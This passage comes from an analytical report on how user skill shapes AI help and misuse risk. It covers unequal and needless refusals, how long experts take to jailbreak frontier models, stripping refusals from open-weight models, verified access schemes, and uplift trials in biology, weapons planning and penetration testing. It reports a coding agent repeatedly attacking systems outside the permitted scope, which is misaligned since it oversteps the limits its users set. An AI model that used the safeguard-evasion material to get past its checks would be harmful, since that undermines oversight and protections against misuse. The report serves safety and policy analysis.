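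A gap between groups can still matter when it isn't growing, if the stakes are high. If one group gets the right answer 2 percentage points less often, it gets 20 more wrong answers in every 1,000 uses. Those mistakes do little harm if they only make emails clumsy, but people could die if the mistakes lead them to stay at home with a bleed around the brain.

But this argument works only if the gap exists in the high-stakes task itself. Rephrasing a complete medical question made no clear difference in Jin and colleagues' test. In Bean and colleagues' experiment, however, people had to pick out the facts and judge the models' suggestions themselves, and they were much less accurate than the models alone. Any gap between more and less skilled users there could be far larger than 2 points.

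## Whether skilled users face fewer restrictions

In most experiments on ordinary tasks, models answer whatever people ask. They sometimes refuse questions about medicine, security, law and politics, where prompting skill could help people avoid needless refusals or deliberately get past safeguards.

### Who gets needless refusals

Researchers first documented unequal refusals in models that are now old. Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, preceded by short user biographies. According to a summary in *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), all three models were less accurate and withheld information more often when the biography described someone with little education, weak English or a home outside the US. *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (2024) found that GPT-3.5's refusals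 varied with a user's stated age, gender and ethnicity. They also varied with the sports team a user supported, apparently because the model inferred political views from it.

Outright refusals of medical questions now seem rare, at least in formal tests. *HealMed* (2026) collected 400 answers in each of nine languages from each of four commercial models. GPT-4o refused about 16 of 3,600 questions (0.44%), and 14 of those refusals were in Swahili or Zulu. The newer GPT-5.4 refused about two, and Gemini-3-Flash refused none.

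Refusals were much more common in *Who's Asking?* (2025), which used simulated health questions from people in different roles and included some small open models. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) looked at milder forms of caution in 35,055 answers from 41 models, using the same mental health cases for each role. The table combines their results.

| Role the user states | Question refused | Answer advises seeing a professional | Answer says the model isn't qualified |
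|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | – | – |
| Patient | 15% | 95% | 14% |
| Caregiver | 9% | 95% | 14% |
| Health professional | 5% | 66% | 6% |

(The last two columns give a single figure for patients and caregivers together.)

A nurse who mentions her work may therefore get slightly fewer refusals than if she had mentioned no role, but a patient who explains their situation may get more. This is awkward because leaving out personal details was one of the main reasons people got poor medical advice in Bean and colleagues' experiment. *Who's Asking?* suggests that signs of vulnerability in patients' questions make models more cautious. Answers to patients also contained 15% less medical knowledge on average. Claiming expertise reduced refusals, but answers to professionals contained about as much medical knowledge as answers to people who stated no role.

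Advising patients more often than clinicians to see a professional is mostly reasonable, since clinicians are professionals themselves. The extra advice does patients little harm if the rest of the answer is just as useful.

Education is probably more closely related to prompting skill than race or age are, and it seems to have a fairly small effect on refusals. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models political questions along with a biography of the user. In two Llama models, refusal rates differed by 2 to 6 percentage points across levels of education, age and gender, but by 8 to 17 points across ideologies and races. The models refused the same question more often when the biography suggested that the user was conservative. Users can't avoid this by writing better prompts unless they hide who they are.

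### When an explanation backfires

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) studied requests from people who defend computer systems and found that models refused more often when the user said they were authorised to do the work. The paper suggests that an explicit justification may signal that the request is sensitive, or that models may have learned to associate such claims with attackers, who often make them falsely.

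*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) found the same in criminal law, where adding a claim of official authority to harmless requests increased refusals in four small models of the kind an institution might run on its own computers. The effect was much weaker in German than in French, so it probably depends on quirks of training rather than a deliberate policy.

A model could have good reason to treat claims of authorisation with suspicion. Suppose 1,000 people ask a security question that could help with an attack, and ten of them are attackers. Eight of the ten claim authorisation because they need a cover story, while only 198 of the 990 legitimate users mention theirs. Attackers then make up 3.9% of the 206 people who claim authorisation and 0.25% of those who don't, a roughly 15-fold difference. But 96% of the people who make the claim are telling the truth, so a model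 that refused all of them would turn away about 25 legitimate users for every attacker.

Polished English does not always help users avoid refusals, either. Haq and Saldías asked two small open models, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B, to continue 2,219 sentence openings from Wikipedia about gender, race, religion and politics. Some requests stated the user's race or nationality, while others signalled it through African American or Singaporean English. The models refused more often when told that the user was Black, but almost never refused requests written in dialect. Their answers to the dialect requests were also somewhat closer to the original Wikipedia text, though more negative in tone, especially on politics and religion.

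For the dialect requests, the researchers used one fixed sentence per dialect, which they refined with a model's help instead of having native speakers write it. The difference may therefore come from an informal tone or a particular phrase rather than from dialect. Still, the result seems to conflict with the idea that models give their fullest help only to people who write standard English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues described weak English in a biography instead of having someone write in it.

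These experiments all vary what users reveal about themselves. None tests whether experienced users recover better from a needless refusal, for instance by clarifying a harmless purpose that the model misread. Experienced users probably have this skill and benefit from it, but using it takes time. *Defensive Refusal Bias* points out that defenders dealing with a live attack don't have time to stop and rephrase, while attackers can use tools that never refuse.

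If models stopped refusing harmless requests, this part of prompting skill would lose its value. Developers can't achieve this just by making models refuse less often, because the models would then answer more harmful requests too. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures both how reliably models refuse harmful requests, including under common forms of attack, and whether they still answer harmless ones.

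### How hard it is to get past safeguards

Experts can get past most safeguards if they have enough time. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests in which specialists posed as attackers. For every system they tested, they found at least one attack that worked across a range of harmful requests. The answers they extracted were almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

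An expert needed ten minutes to get one leading model to help with biological misuse. Another model, released six months later, took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long. The institute expects a novice would need far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack, but it reports no test of this.

Those two models don't show that safeguards improved everywhere. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and the institute found it much easier to get help with other kinds of harm. Basic, widely available attacks worked on some recent systems, and models answered some harmful requests without any attack. More capable models were not reliably better protected. Capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks (R² = 0.097), and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort developers put into their defences.

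More recent tests also show large differences between developers. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300. Those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against FAR.AI's attacks, though other attacks might succeed. An attacker can choose the least protected model that is capable enough for the task, so strong safeguards on two models do little to stop someone who can use a less protected one.

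*Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the safety-testing company Gray Swan, reports that single attempts to get help with chemical weapons succeeded 5.7% of the time against Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If every attempt had the same independent chance, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 12 attempts against Neon and 50 against Astra. Real attempts aren't independent, and a developer that notices them can close the account, so a low success rate per attempt protects much better when someone is watching for repeated attempts. The attacks come from public competitions, so these rates apply to practised attackers rather than ordinary users.

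Skill at getting past safeguards matters mainly where the safeguards are strong, because almost anyone can get past weak ones. In one experiment on dangerous tasks, 89.6% of novices showed no difficulty with the safeguards.

### Why this skill is a weak barrier over time

A safeguard that only an expert can defeat stops everyone else only until the expert shares the result. In the AI Security Institute's ten-minute success, for example, the expert found and applied a weakness that was already public. In the seven-hour test, the expert had to develop a new attack. The fortyfold difference is therefore partly due to the extra time it takes to invent an attack rather than copy one. If that expert shared the new attack with 99 other people, the seven hours of expert effort would average about four minutes per person.

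AI companies have begun to treat attacks on safeguards as more dangerous if they are easy to copy. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposes to grade these attacks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easily people can deploy them. An attack that took months to discover could still be graded as highly dangerous if a beginner could use it in a minute.

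Openly released models further reduce the skill needed to get past safeguards. Anyone can download an open-weight model, and the AI Security Institute notes that people can cheaply remove its trained refusals and switch off any separate monitoring. The developer can't fix a copy that someone else is running. Someone who knows how to make these changes can also share the altered copy, so its users need no skill at getting past safeguards.

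Open-weight models used to lag further behind closed ones, so the problem seemed less urgent. In cybersecurity, the AI Security Institute found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag was six to ten months. Safeguards on a closed model may therefore keep a given cyber capability from unskilled attackers for only about half a year. The lag could be different in biology, and running a large open model requires buying or renting expensive hardware.

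Defenders of stronger safeguards can reply that a delay is valuable and that developers can lengthen it. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on which safeguards developers use and how they test them. The evidence supports this for closed models. The institute's seven-hour test came after several companies had added new layers of protection, and FAR.AI found that two of the four models it tested withstood the same attacks. A company that runs its own model can also fix a weakness once it learns of it, so that the attack stops working for everyone at once.

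Whether expertise remains a barrier depends on how quickly developers block new attacks compared with how quickly other people copy them. Few people can benefit from an expert's attack if the developer blocks it within a day, but the expertise it originally took hardly matters if the attack circulates for months or the model is open-weight. The AI Security Institute similarly expects safeguards to delay misuse rather than prevent it, giving defenders an "adaptation buffer" to prepare before a capability becomes cheap and widely available.

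### Permission instead of skill

Verified access could reduce both needless refusals and misuse, because the model's response would no longer depend on an unsupported claim. In the example of 1,000 people, suppose a company checks the 206 who claim authorisation and approves 150 of the 198 legitimate users but only one of the eight attackers. Attackers make up 3.9% of those who claim authorisation but only 0.7% of those approved, which may be low enough to give the approved group more help, although the other 48 legitimate users would still be excluded.

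OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026 with automated identity checks. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, the company later added higher tiers for people who provide further proof that they defend computer systems. *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the April expansion was meant to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) says that access should be broad among defenders but increase with trust, validation and safeguards.

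| Scheme | Who qualifies | What they get |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber | Individuals who verify their identity; companies that apply for a team | Cyber capabilities that depend on their tier |
| Its highest tiers | People and organisations with further proof; at first, the most permissive tier took only vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers | GPT-5.4-Cyber, with fewer restrictions on some security tasks |
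| OpenAI's Daybreak | Vetted business customers and security practitioners | OpenAI's most capable models for dual-use security work |
| Google's Fairwind Program | Selected cyber defenders, then other trusted partners | Early access to Gemini 4 Carbon |

Individuals can apply for Trusted Access through ChatGPT, while companies go through OpenAI's sales staff, according to the news site TestingCatalog. Daybreak asks for extra identification and a description of the applicant's professional use. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that these checks won't prevent all misuse. An approved employee can turn malicious, or an attacker can steal an approved account. Getting access this way still takes skill, but at fraud or theft rather than prompting. An identity check also leaves a record that investigators can follow.

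Some companies have held back entire models rather than particular kinds of answer. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October 2026 and gave it first to selected cyber defenders, as TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon* describes. The model can find software weaknesses, check whether they can be exploited and write repairs, so early access gave defenders time to fix problems before attackers had the same tool.

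The head start lasted less than two weeks. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Consumers no longer needed permission, but *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that they needed a subscription starting at $100 a month in the US. Prices for developers were also due to double on 1 December.

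Anthropic has been more restrictive. In early 2026 it chose not to release its Mythos model to the public, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, FAR.AI's account of a research meeting. In November, Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful use. He wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic also delayed its own staff's full use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

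Anthropic separately decided to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Lotz (2026) covers in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, but only the release pause directly affects who can use existing models. While the pause lasts, Anthropic's employees and a few outside evaluators with similar access can use models that the public can't. Ruth can't make up for that by uploading better records or asking better questions.

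Verified access favours people who can document a role that the company recognises. A security engineer at a large firm can do this easily. A student, a self-taught researcher or a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software may do equally legitimate work but find it harder to document. OpenAI has tried to reduce this problem by including open-source security teams among its first partners and letting individuals apply. Even so, a small business like Ruth's café would mostly benefit indirectly, through safer software from companies that have access.

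All of these schemes are for cybersecurity, and the approach is harder to apply to biology. A security professional can often show which network or program they protect. A biologist can show that they work at a university or company, but that is weak evidence of what they intend, and trained biologists are better able than novices to act on dangerous advice. Requiring such a job would also exclude some students and independent researchers. The AI Security Institute suggests that developers can more easily block misuse when the requests involved have few legitimate uses. A company could therefore refuse all direct requests for help with weapons, and reserve verification for research that overlaps with weapons work, such as developing vaccines against dangerous viruses.

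## What people achieved with AI in tests of dangerous tasks

How much a safeguard matters depends on how much the model would help someone who got past it. Researchers measure this with uplift studies, in which volunteers answer questions about dangerous work, write plans that nobody carries out, or practise similar procedures with harmless materials. Most early studies were small. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) lists several. RAND compared 15 teams planning a biological attack and found no significant effect of AI. OpenAI tested 100 people and found mild uplift at most. Anthropic's 2025 trials had only eight to ten people in each group.

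Four experiments published in 2026 cover a wider range of tasks and offer some evidence on how much of the models' capability people were able to use.

### Biology problems on a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices who had AI with novices who had only the internet. The researchers, mostly from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used eight sets of biology tasks. Some were multiple-choice questions, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

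Ten of the 57 participants, mostly from subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered questions, alternating between using AI and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program. Each typically did one long task, and the researchers chose at random whether they could use AI for it. Those with AI could switch between several leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

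After statistical adjustment, accuracy rose from about 5% with the internet alone to over 17% with AI. The paper describes novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, and a later review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), repeats this. But 4.16 is an odds ratio. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so the calculation is:

Odds without AI: 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.0526

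Odds with AI: 0.0526 × 4.16 = 0.219

Accuracy with AI: 0.219 / 1.219 = 18%

AI therefore multiplied accuracy by about 3.5. The accuracy ratio and the odds ratio are close when right answers are rare, but they can differ a lot otherwise. For example, going from 40% to 80% doubles accuracy but multiplies the odds of a right answer by six.

The odds ratio has a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. If novices' accuracy without AI is exactly 5%, their accuracy with AI would be between 12% and 27%. Even 12% would be a large improvement, though novices would still be wrong most of the time.

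| Task set | Novices with AI | Experts without AI | Models alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 22.2% | – |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 31.0% | 41.1% (average) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 32.5% | 49.2% |
| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | – | 60.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | – | 10.7% (average), 21.1% (best) |

With only the internet, novices scored 5.1% on the virology test and 10.4% on the pathogen test. With AI, they outscored the experts on both. But the comparison favors the novices, because they had up to an hour and a half per question and the experts had 15 to 30 minutes. The experts also had no AI, so the result doesn't show that expertise stops mattering once everyone has AI.

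Models alone beat AI-assisted novices by 24 points on the molecular biology test and by 18 points on LAB-Bench, a set of practical research questions. The models received only a plain request without worked examples, so their best obtainable performance may be higher and the elicitation gap larger. The medical-advice experiment also found that people using models did worse than the models alone.

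One likely reason for the gap is that novices didn't trust the models enough. The researchers had a language model label what participants wrote about their work, and by its count 83.1% checked a model's output at some point and 51.9% were unsure which model's answer to believe. Zhang and colleagues report that participants who deferred more to the models tended to score better. On these tests the models were usually more accurate than the person checking them, so a novice's correction was often a mistake. The same deference would be a bad habit on tasks where the models are less reliable.

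Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, is the main exception. Novices with AI beat even the best model on it. Zhang and colleagues suggest that going back and forth with a model is particularly valuable on less structured questions. That may be true, but this result is weak evidence for it because the researchers used only 18 of the exam's questions. The novices' score of 27.8% amounts to five right answers, and the best model's score to about four. Novices could also spend up to four hours on a question and search the web. Some of them found exam questions posted online in full, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on this exam early.

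AI made no significant difference on the longest task, a virology design problem. Novices scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Both groups had received a scientific paper containing much of what they needed, so there was less for a model to find.

Novices were overconfident both with and without AI, but somewhat less so with it. When they said they were 100% confident, they were right about 45% of the time with AI and 35% without it. A person who intended harm would have the same trouble telling a correct answer from a wrong one.

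The participants were novices in biology, but some had experience in prompt engineering or in testing language models. Zhang and colleagues don't report whether those people did better. The study therefore shows that novices as a group left a lot of capability unused, but not whether the ones with that experience used more of it.

### What the 89.6% figure means

The same study is the source of the widely quoted figure that 89.6% of novices had little difficulty with safeguards. The figure is based on what participants wrote after each task about how it had gone. The labelling model marked any response that described a struggle with refusals or safety filters, and 10.4% of participants described one. The 89.6% are everyone else, including anyone who met a refusal but didn't mention it. The study didn't measure how often the models refused.

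All the published percentages for the AI group fit a total of 77, although the study had only 57 people. The researchers probably counted people more than once if they worked on several task sets. If so, the labelling model found difficulty in 8 of 77 cases.

The labels may also be unreliable. The labelling model applied a separate label, for refusals by an AI model, to 24.7% of the AI group and 22.1% of the group without AI. People in the second group had no model to refuse them, so the labelling model may have counted remarks about something else.

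The 89.6% figure suggests that safeguards rarely got in the way of this work. But much of the work consisted of exam questions, which look more like homework than a request for help with a weapon. On the long virology task, two of the four models tested on their own refused most or all of the requests. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how easily a novice could get help with an openly harmful request.

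### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people could carry out laboratory procedures, which is harder than answering questions about them. The research organisation Active Site gave 153 people access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Most were undergraduates, and about half studied a biological subject, but none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques.

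The researchers randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the separate filters that screen for dangerous requests, so the trial didn't test safeguards. Participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. They knew the goals but had to find out how to reach them, and could try as often as they liked.

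The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2%), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The table gives the rates for individual tasks, some calculated from the reported differences and ratios.

| Task | Internet alone | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6% | 81.8% |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% |
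| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% |
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% |

None of these differences in success was statistically significant. The difference for growing cells came closest (P = 0.059), and it was significant among people who attended nearly every session, of whom 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without it. People with AI also succeeded at this task about six days sooner.

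The trial had little chance of detecting a moderate effect on the main measure, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The researchers therefore also combined the evidence from all five tasks. They estimate that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI probably helps, with an 85.5% chance that the multiplier is above 1. The data are compatible with a small harm or a large benefit, but not with the sort of tenfold increase that would turn most novices into competent technicians. This analysis deserves somewhat less weight because the researchers chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

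Partial progress followed the same pattern. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of people who reached the step was larger in the AI group than in the comparison group.

### Did skill with AI matter in the laboratory?

All participants had four hours of AI training before the researchers assigned them to groups. It covered prompting, uploading images and documents, and dealing with false statements by models. This short course was not enough to produce large gains, but the trial can't show how much it helped because there was no untrained group.

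Hong and colleagues then checked whether AI helped people more if they had used it more before the trial. They tested this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. They detected no effect of prior experience (P = 0.12), and the estimate was in the unexpected direction, with more experienced AI users doing slightly worse in the AI group and slightly better in the internet group.

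The 95% interval for the ratio between the two groups' odds ratios runs from 0.28 to 1.16, so a large advantage for experienced AI users looks unlikely on this task. But participants rated their own experience, and the training may have evened out the differences. The models also gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, so a skilled user had less to add.

The amount of use didn't predict success either, though this result is much less certain. Some people hardly used the models, while the heaviest user went through 1.4 million tokens. An increase of one standard deviation in use multiplied the odds of success by 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, so heavy use could have made a big difference or none. People who were stuck may also have asked more questions, which would hide any benefit.

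Participants had more trouble getting accurate, specific help with assembling DNA. The models often suggested the wrong materials. The AI group placed their first order sooner than the internet group, but ordered the correct materials at about the same rate. Over the eight weeks, the AI group's belief that AI was helping them declined, while the internet group's belief that AI would have helped rose.

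Hong and colleagues attribute this partly to the models and partly to how participants prompted them, and suggest that using the models well may take more prompting expertise than the participants had. Their data can't separate the two causes. One way to separate them would be to give an experienced biologist the same models and problem. If the biologist got correct materials from the models, the novices' questions were to blame.

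A language model can't do laboratory work by itself, so there is also no model-only result to compare with. The relevant best case would be a novice who asked the model questions written by an expert prompter. Nobody in the trial worked that way, so the size of the elicitation gap in the laboratory is unknown.

### Written attack plans

Amazon's study, by Gupta and colleagues, is the largest of the four. In it, 527 non-experts wrote attack plans covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For the first three, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have a degree in the subject. Experts scored the plans without knowing which participants had used AI.

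One group planned for a day with only the internet. A second had a then-unreleased Amazon model. A third planned without AI on the first day and revised the plan with the model on the second. Amazon counted uplift as material only if some aspect of the plans improved both for people who started with AI and for people who revised with it. Each improvement had to be statistically significant and at least a tenth of the scale.

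| Type of threat | Rated as expert-level instruction | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | not confirmed |
| Radiological | 68% | confirmed |
| Nuclear | 26% | not confirmed |
| Biological | 19% | not confirmed |

The experts rated the model's instruction about equally highly for chemical and radiological threats, but the table shows confirmed uplift only for radiological ones. A model can therefore give expert-level instruction without making the resulting plans much better than an internet search would. Perhaps the public information on chemical threats was already good enough, or perhaps participants didn't use what the model told them. There is no way to tell which, because Amazon didn't have the model write complete plans alone.

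The model may have helped even where the result was "not confirmed". The chemical plans improved in some practical, non-scientific respects when people revised them with AI. In at least one area, starting with AI and revising with AI had significant effects in opposite directions, and the rule for material uplift would exclude both. The rule is still reasonable, because nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement on the second day could have come from having four more hours.

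Amazon changed the model's training and filters in response. When it repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded any of the limits. The table therefore describes an earlier version that was never available to the public.

Registrants answered questions about their experience with language models, and Amazon tried to spread the levels of experience evenly across the three groups, which makes the comparison between them fairer. But Gupta and colleagues don't report results by AI experience, so readers can't tell whether skilled users wrote more dangerous plans. If Amazon published that breakdown, the study could probably provide better evidence on this question than any of the other experiments, because it had 527 participants.

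The chat records contain 6,829 conversations for 353 AI-assisted plans, about 19 per plan, with around four messages in each. Participants seem to have consulted the model briefly and often instead of developing the plan in one long exchange. Staff helped with technical problems, checked that plans were complete and handed out a sample plan in advance. People working alone would not have that support.

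### A small trial with 2026 models

The models in the two biology experiments date from mid-2025, and current ones are far more capable. In November 2026, the AI company Reflection published a newer trial in its *Beam Model Technical Report*. Ten novices planned a biological threat with Beam, Reflection's new model, and ten others used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The participants didn't know which model they had.

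The trial found no statistically significant difference between the models, but with ten people in each group, it would probably have detected only a very large one. The trial can help Reflection judge whether Beam adds to the risk from a model people can already use. It doesn't measure uplift as the other experiments do, because it had no group with only the internet, so the result could have looked the same even if both models had made novices far more capable.

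Participants had no laboratory, and nobody tested whether their plans would work. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models. Until such trials produce results, there is no good estimate of what a novice can do in a laboratory with a current model.

### Breaking into computer networks

The fourth experiment tested people who already had practical experience of penetration testing, which means breaking into a computer system with the owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Automation*, recruited 40 such people and paired them, mainly by experience. One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use the coding agent Claude Code running on a DeepSeek model. Everyone had eight hours to attack an identical practice network. The researchers also ran the same agent on the network once without a person.

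Participants scored points for each weakness they demonstrated, with more points for serious ones.

| | People without AI | People with AI | Agent alone (one run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Median score | 13.0 | 56.5 | – |
| Highest score | 158 | 135 | – |
| Average number of weaknesses | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | no |
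| Tested systems outside the permitted area | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | yes |

The person with AI did better in 18 of the 20 pairs. AI raised the median score more than fourfold, but the best result came from someone without it. This suggests that AI helped ordinary testers a lot and the best testers less, though the highest score in each group depends on one person.

Yu and colleagues sorted participants into four levels of experience and used these levels for matching, but they don't report results by level. Each group had three people at the top level, ten at the next, six at the third and only one at the lowest, so even a full breakdown would provide almost no evidence about beginners. The experiment shows that AI helps people who know the field a great deal, but it doesn't show whether the most experienced of them benefit more or less than the others.

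The agent alone scored higher than the average person using it, much as the models in the biology experiment beat the novices. But in its one run it didn't get into the internal network, while 13 of the people using it did. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that people and agents can achieve things together that neither usually does alone. That is plausible, but one run is very weak evidence. Even if the agent alone were as likely to get in as people with AI were, it would fail 35% of the time.

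The session records are better evidence that the user matters. Participants intervened 1,131 times, and the line of attack changed after about a third of these interventions. In one session, the agent reported that it had run out of options. The participant told it to keep looking, and the agent later broke into the internal network. Another participant got a similar report, accepted it and stopped. Telling an agent to continue takes no technical knowledge, but the user has to suspect that there is more to find.

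Some participants contributed knowledge as well as persistence. One could tell from experience that an attack was taking too long and asked the agent to investigate, and the agent then found the problem and succeeded. But participants' expertise didn't always help the agent. Two people without AI entered the internal network by a route that no AI user managed to exploit, even though one explicitly told the agent to try it.

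People who used more tokens and intervened more often tended to score higher. But in the laboratory, AI use had no clear relationship with success. One difference is that a coding agent carries out the attack itself, so it does more work when it uses more tokens. Getting further into a network could also lead people to use more tokens, because they have more left to explore. Some people used similar numbers of tokens but got very different results.

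AI users also made more mistakes. Experts rejected 25.5% of the weaknesses they reported, compared with about 19% for people without AI. AI users made 505 attempts on systems outside the permitted area, while people without AI made eight. Four people accounted for most of the 505, but the problem was common even without them. Participants had told the agent where the limits were, but it didn't reliably stay within them.

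### Why the answers differ

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* concludes from the two biology experiments that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical work. The headline figures exaggerate the contrast, because the 4.16 for the computer tasks is a ratio of odds and the 1.4 for the laboratory work is a ratio of success rates. As ratios of success rates, the figures are about 3.5 and 1.4. Their uncertainty ranges overlap slightly, since the lower end for the computer tasks is about 2.4 and the upper end for the laboratory work is 2.62.

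The difference is probably real, and part of the explanation is that lack of knowledge was not the only thing holding people back in the laboratory. Suppose AI doubles a novice's chance of planning a procedure correctly, from 40% to 80%, but only one novice in ten can carry out a correct plan by hand. Completion rises from 4% to 8%. In groups of 75 people, that means three successes without AI and six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An exam on the same procedure would capture the full improvement in planning because it wouldn't test whether people could carry out the plan by hand.

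Text is also a poor way to teach some manual skills. Both groups in the laboratory named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model.

Getting useful answers from an AI is also harder in the laboratory. A novice can paste in an exam question, but when cells in an experiment are dying, the novice has to notice what looks wrong and describe it, much as people in the medical-advice experiment had to pick out the important symptoms. A photograph could help, but 40% of the participants with access to AI never uploaded one.

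The division between digital and physical tasks doesn't fully explain these results. Amazon's planning exercise involved no physical work, yet the study found no material uplift for biological threats. AI helped the penetration testers enormously, even though their task was open-ended and gave them no ready-made question to paste into the model. Their agent could act on the network and immediately detect whether an attack had worked, so it could correct many of its own errors. In the laboratory and the planning exercise, a mistake by the model could go unnoticed until the cells died or an expert read the plan.

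AI seems to have helped most when the problem was fully stated, or when the model could act and see the result. This explanation is tentative, because the experiments also differed in their models, participants and measures of success. If it is right, the laboratory result could change quickly once models can operate the equipment themselves. Hong and colleagues similarly warn against applying their estimate to models connected to tools that automate laboratory work.

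## How user skill affects estimates of misuse risk

An uplift study measures how much AI helped its participants, but misuse risk depends on how much AI would help people who would attempt harm. If those people use AI much better or worse than the participants, an accurate study can still lead to a badly wrong estimate of risk.

### One model, two groups of people

Uplift at skill level s is the chance of success with AI minus the chance without it:

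U(s) = P(success with AI at skill s) − P(success without AI at skill s)

How much AI helps a person depends on their skill at using it. A study's overall result is the average benefit across its participants, whereas misuse risk depends on the average benefit across would-be attackers.

In an invented example, 4% of people can complete a harmful task without AI, however good they are at using it.

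| Skill with AI | Success with AI | Uplift | Share of study participants | Share of would-be attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 1 point | 70% | 20% |
| Middle | 15% | 11 points | 25% | 50% |
| High | 40% | 36 points | 5% | 30% |

Study: 0.70 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 + 0.05 × 36 = 5.25 points

Attackers: 0.20 × 1 + 0.50 × 11 + 0.30 × 36 = 16.5 points

The study would be right about its participants and too low for the attackers by a factor of three.

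A small number of skilled users can account for much of the average uplift. Even among the study's participants, the 5% with high skill contribute 1.8 of the 5.25 points, while the 70% with low skill contribute 0.7. If the true share of highly skilled people were 10% and the low-skill share were 65%, average uplift would rise by a third, to 7 points.

Uplift studies tend to include very few highly skilled users. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 researchers who run such studies, and the studies discussed in the interviews had a median of 110 participants. If half of those 110 had AI and 5% were highly skilled, the AI group would contain fewer than three highly skilled users on average. At the same rate, a group of ten, like the one in Reflection's trial of Beam, would have about a 60% chance of containing none.

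The example assumes that skill with AI greatly affects success, which may be false for many dangerous tasks. In the eight-week laboratory trial, more experienced AI users were no better at growing cells. If success with AI were 8%, 9% and 10% at the three levels, uplift would be 4.35 points for the participants and 5.1 for the attackers, so the mix of skill would hardly matter. The published results of the large 2026 trials include little about how outcomes varied with AI skill, so nobody knows which set of numbers is closer to the truth.

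### Subject knowledge can lower uplift

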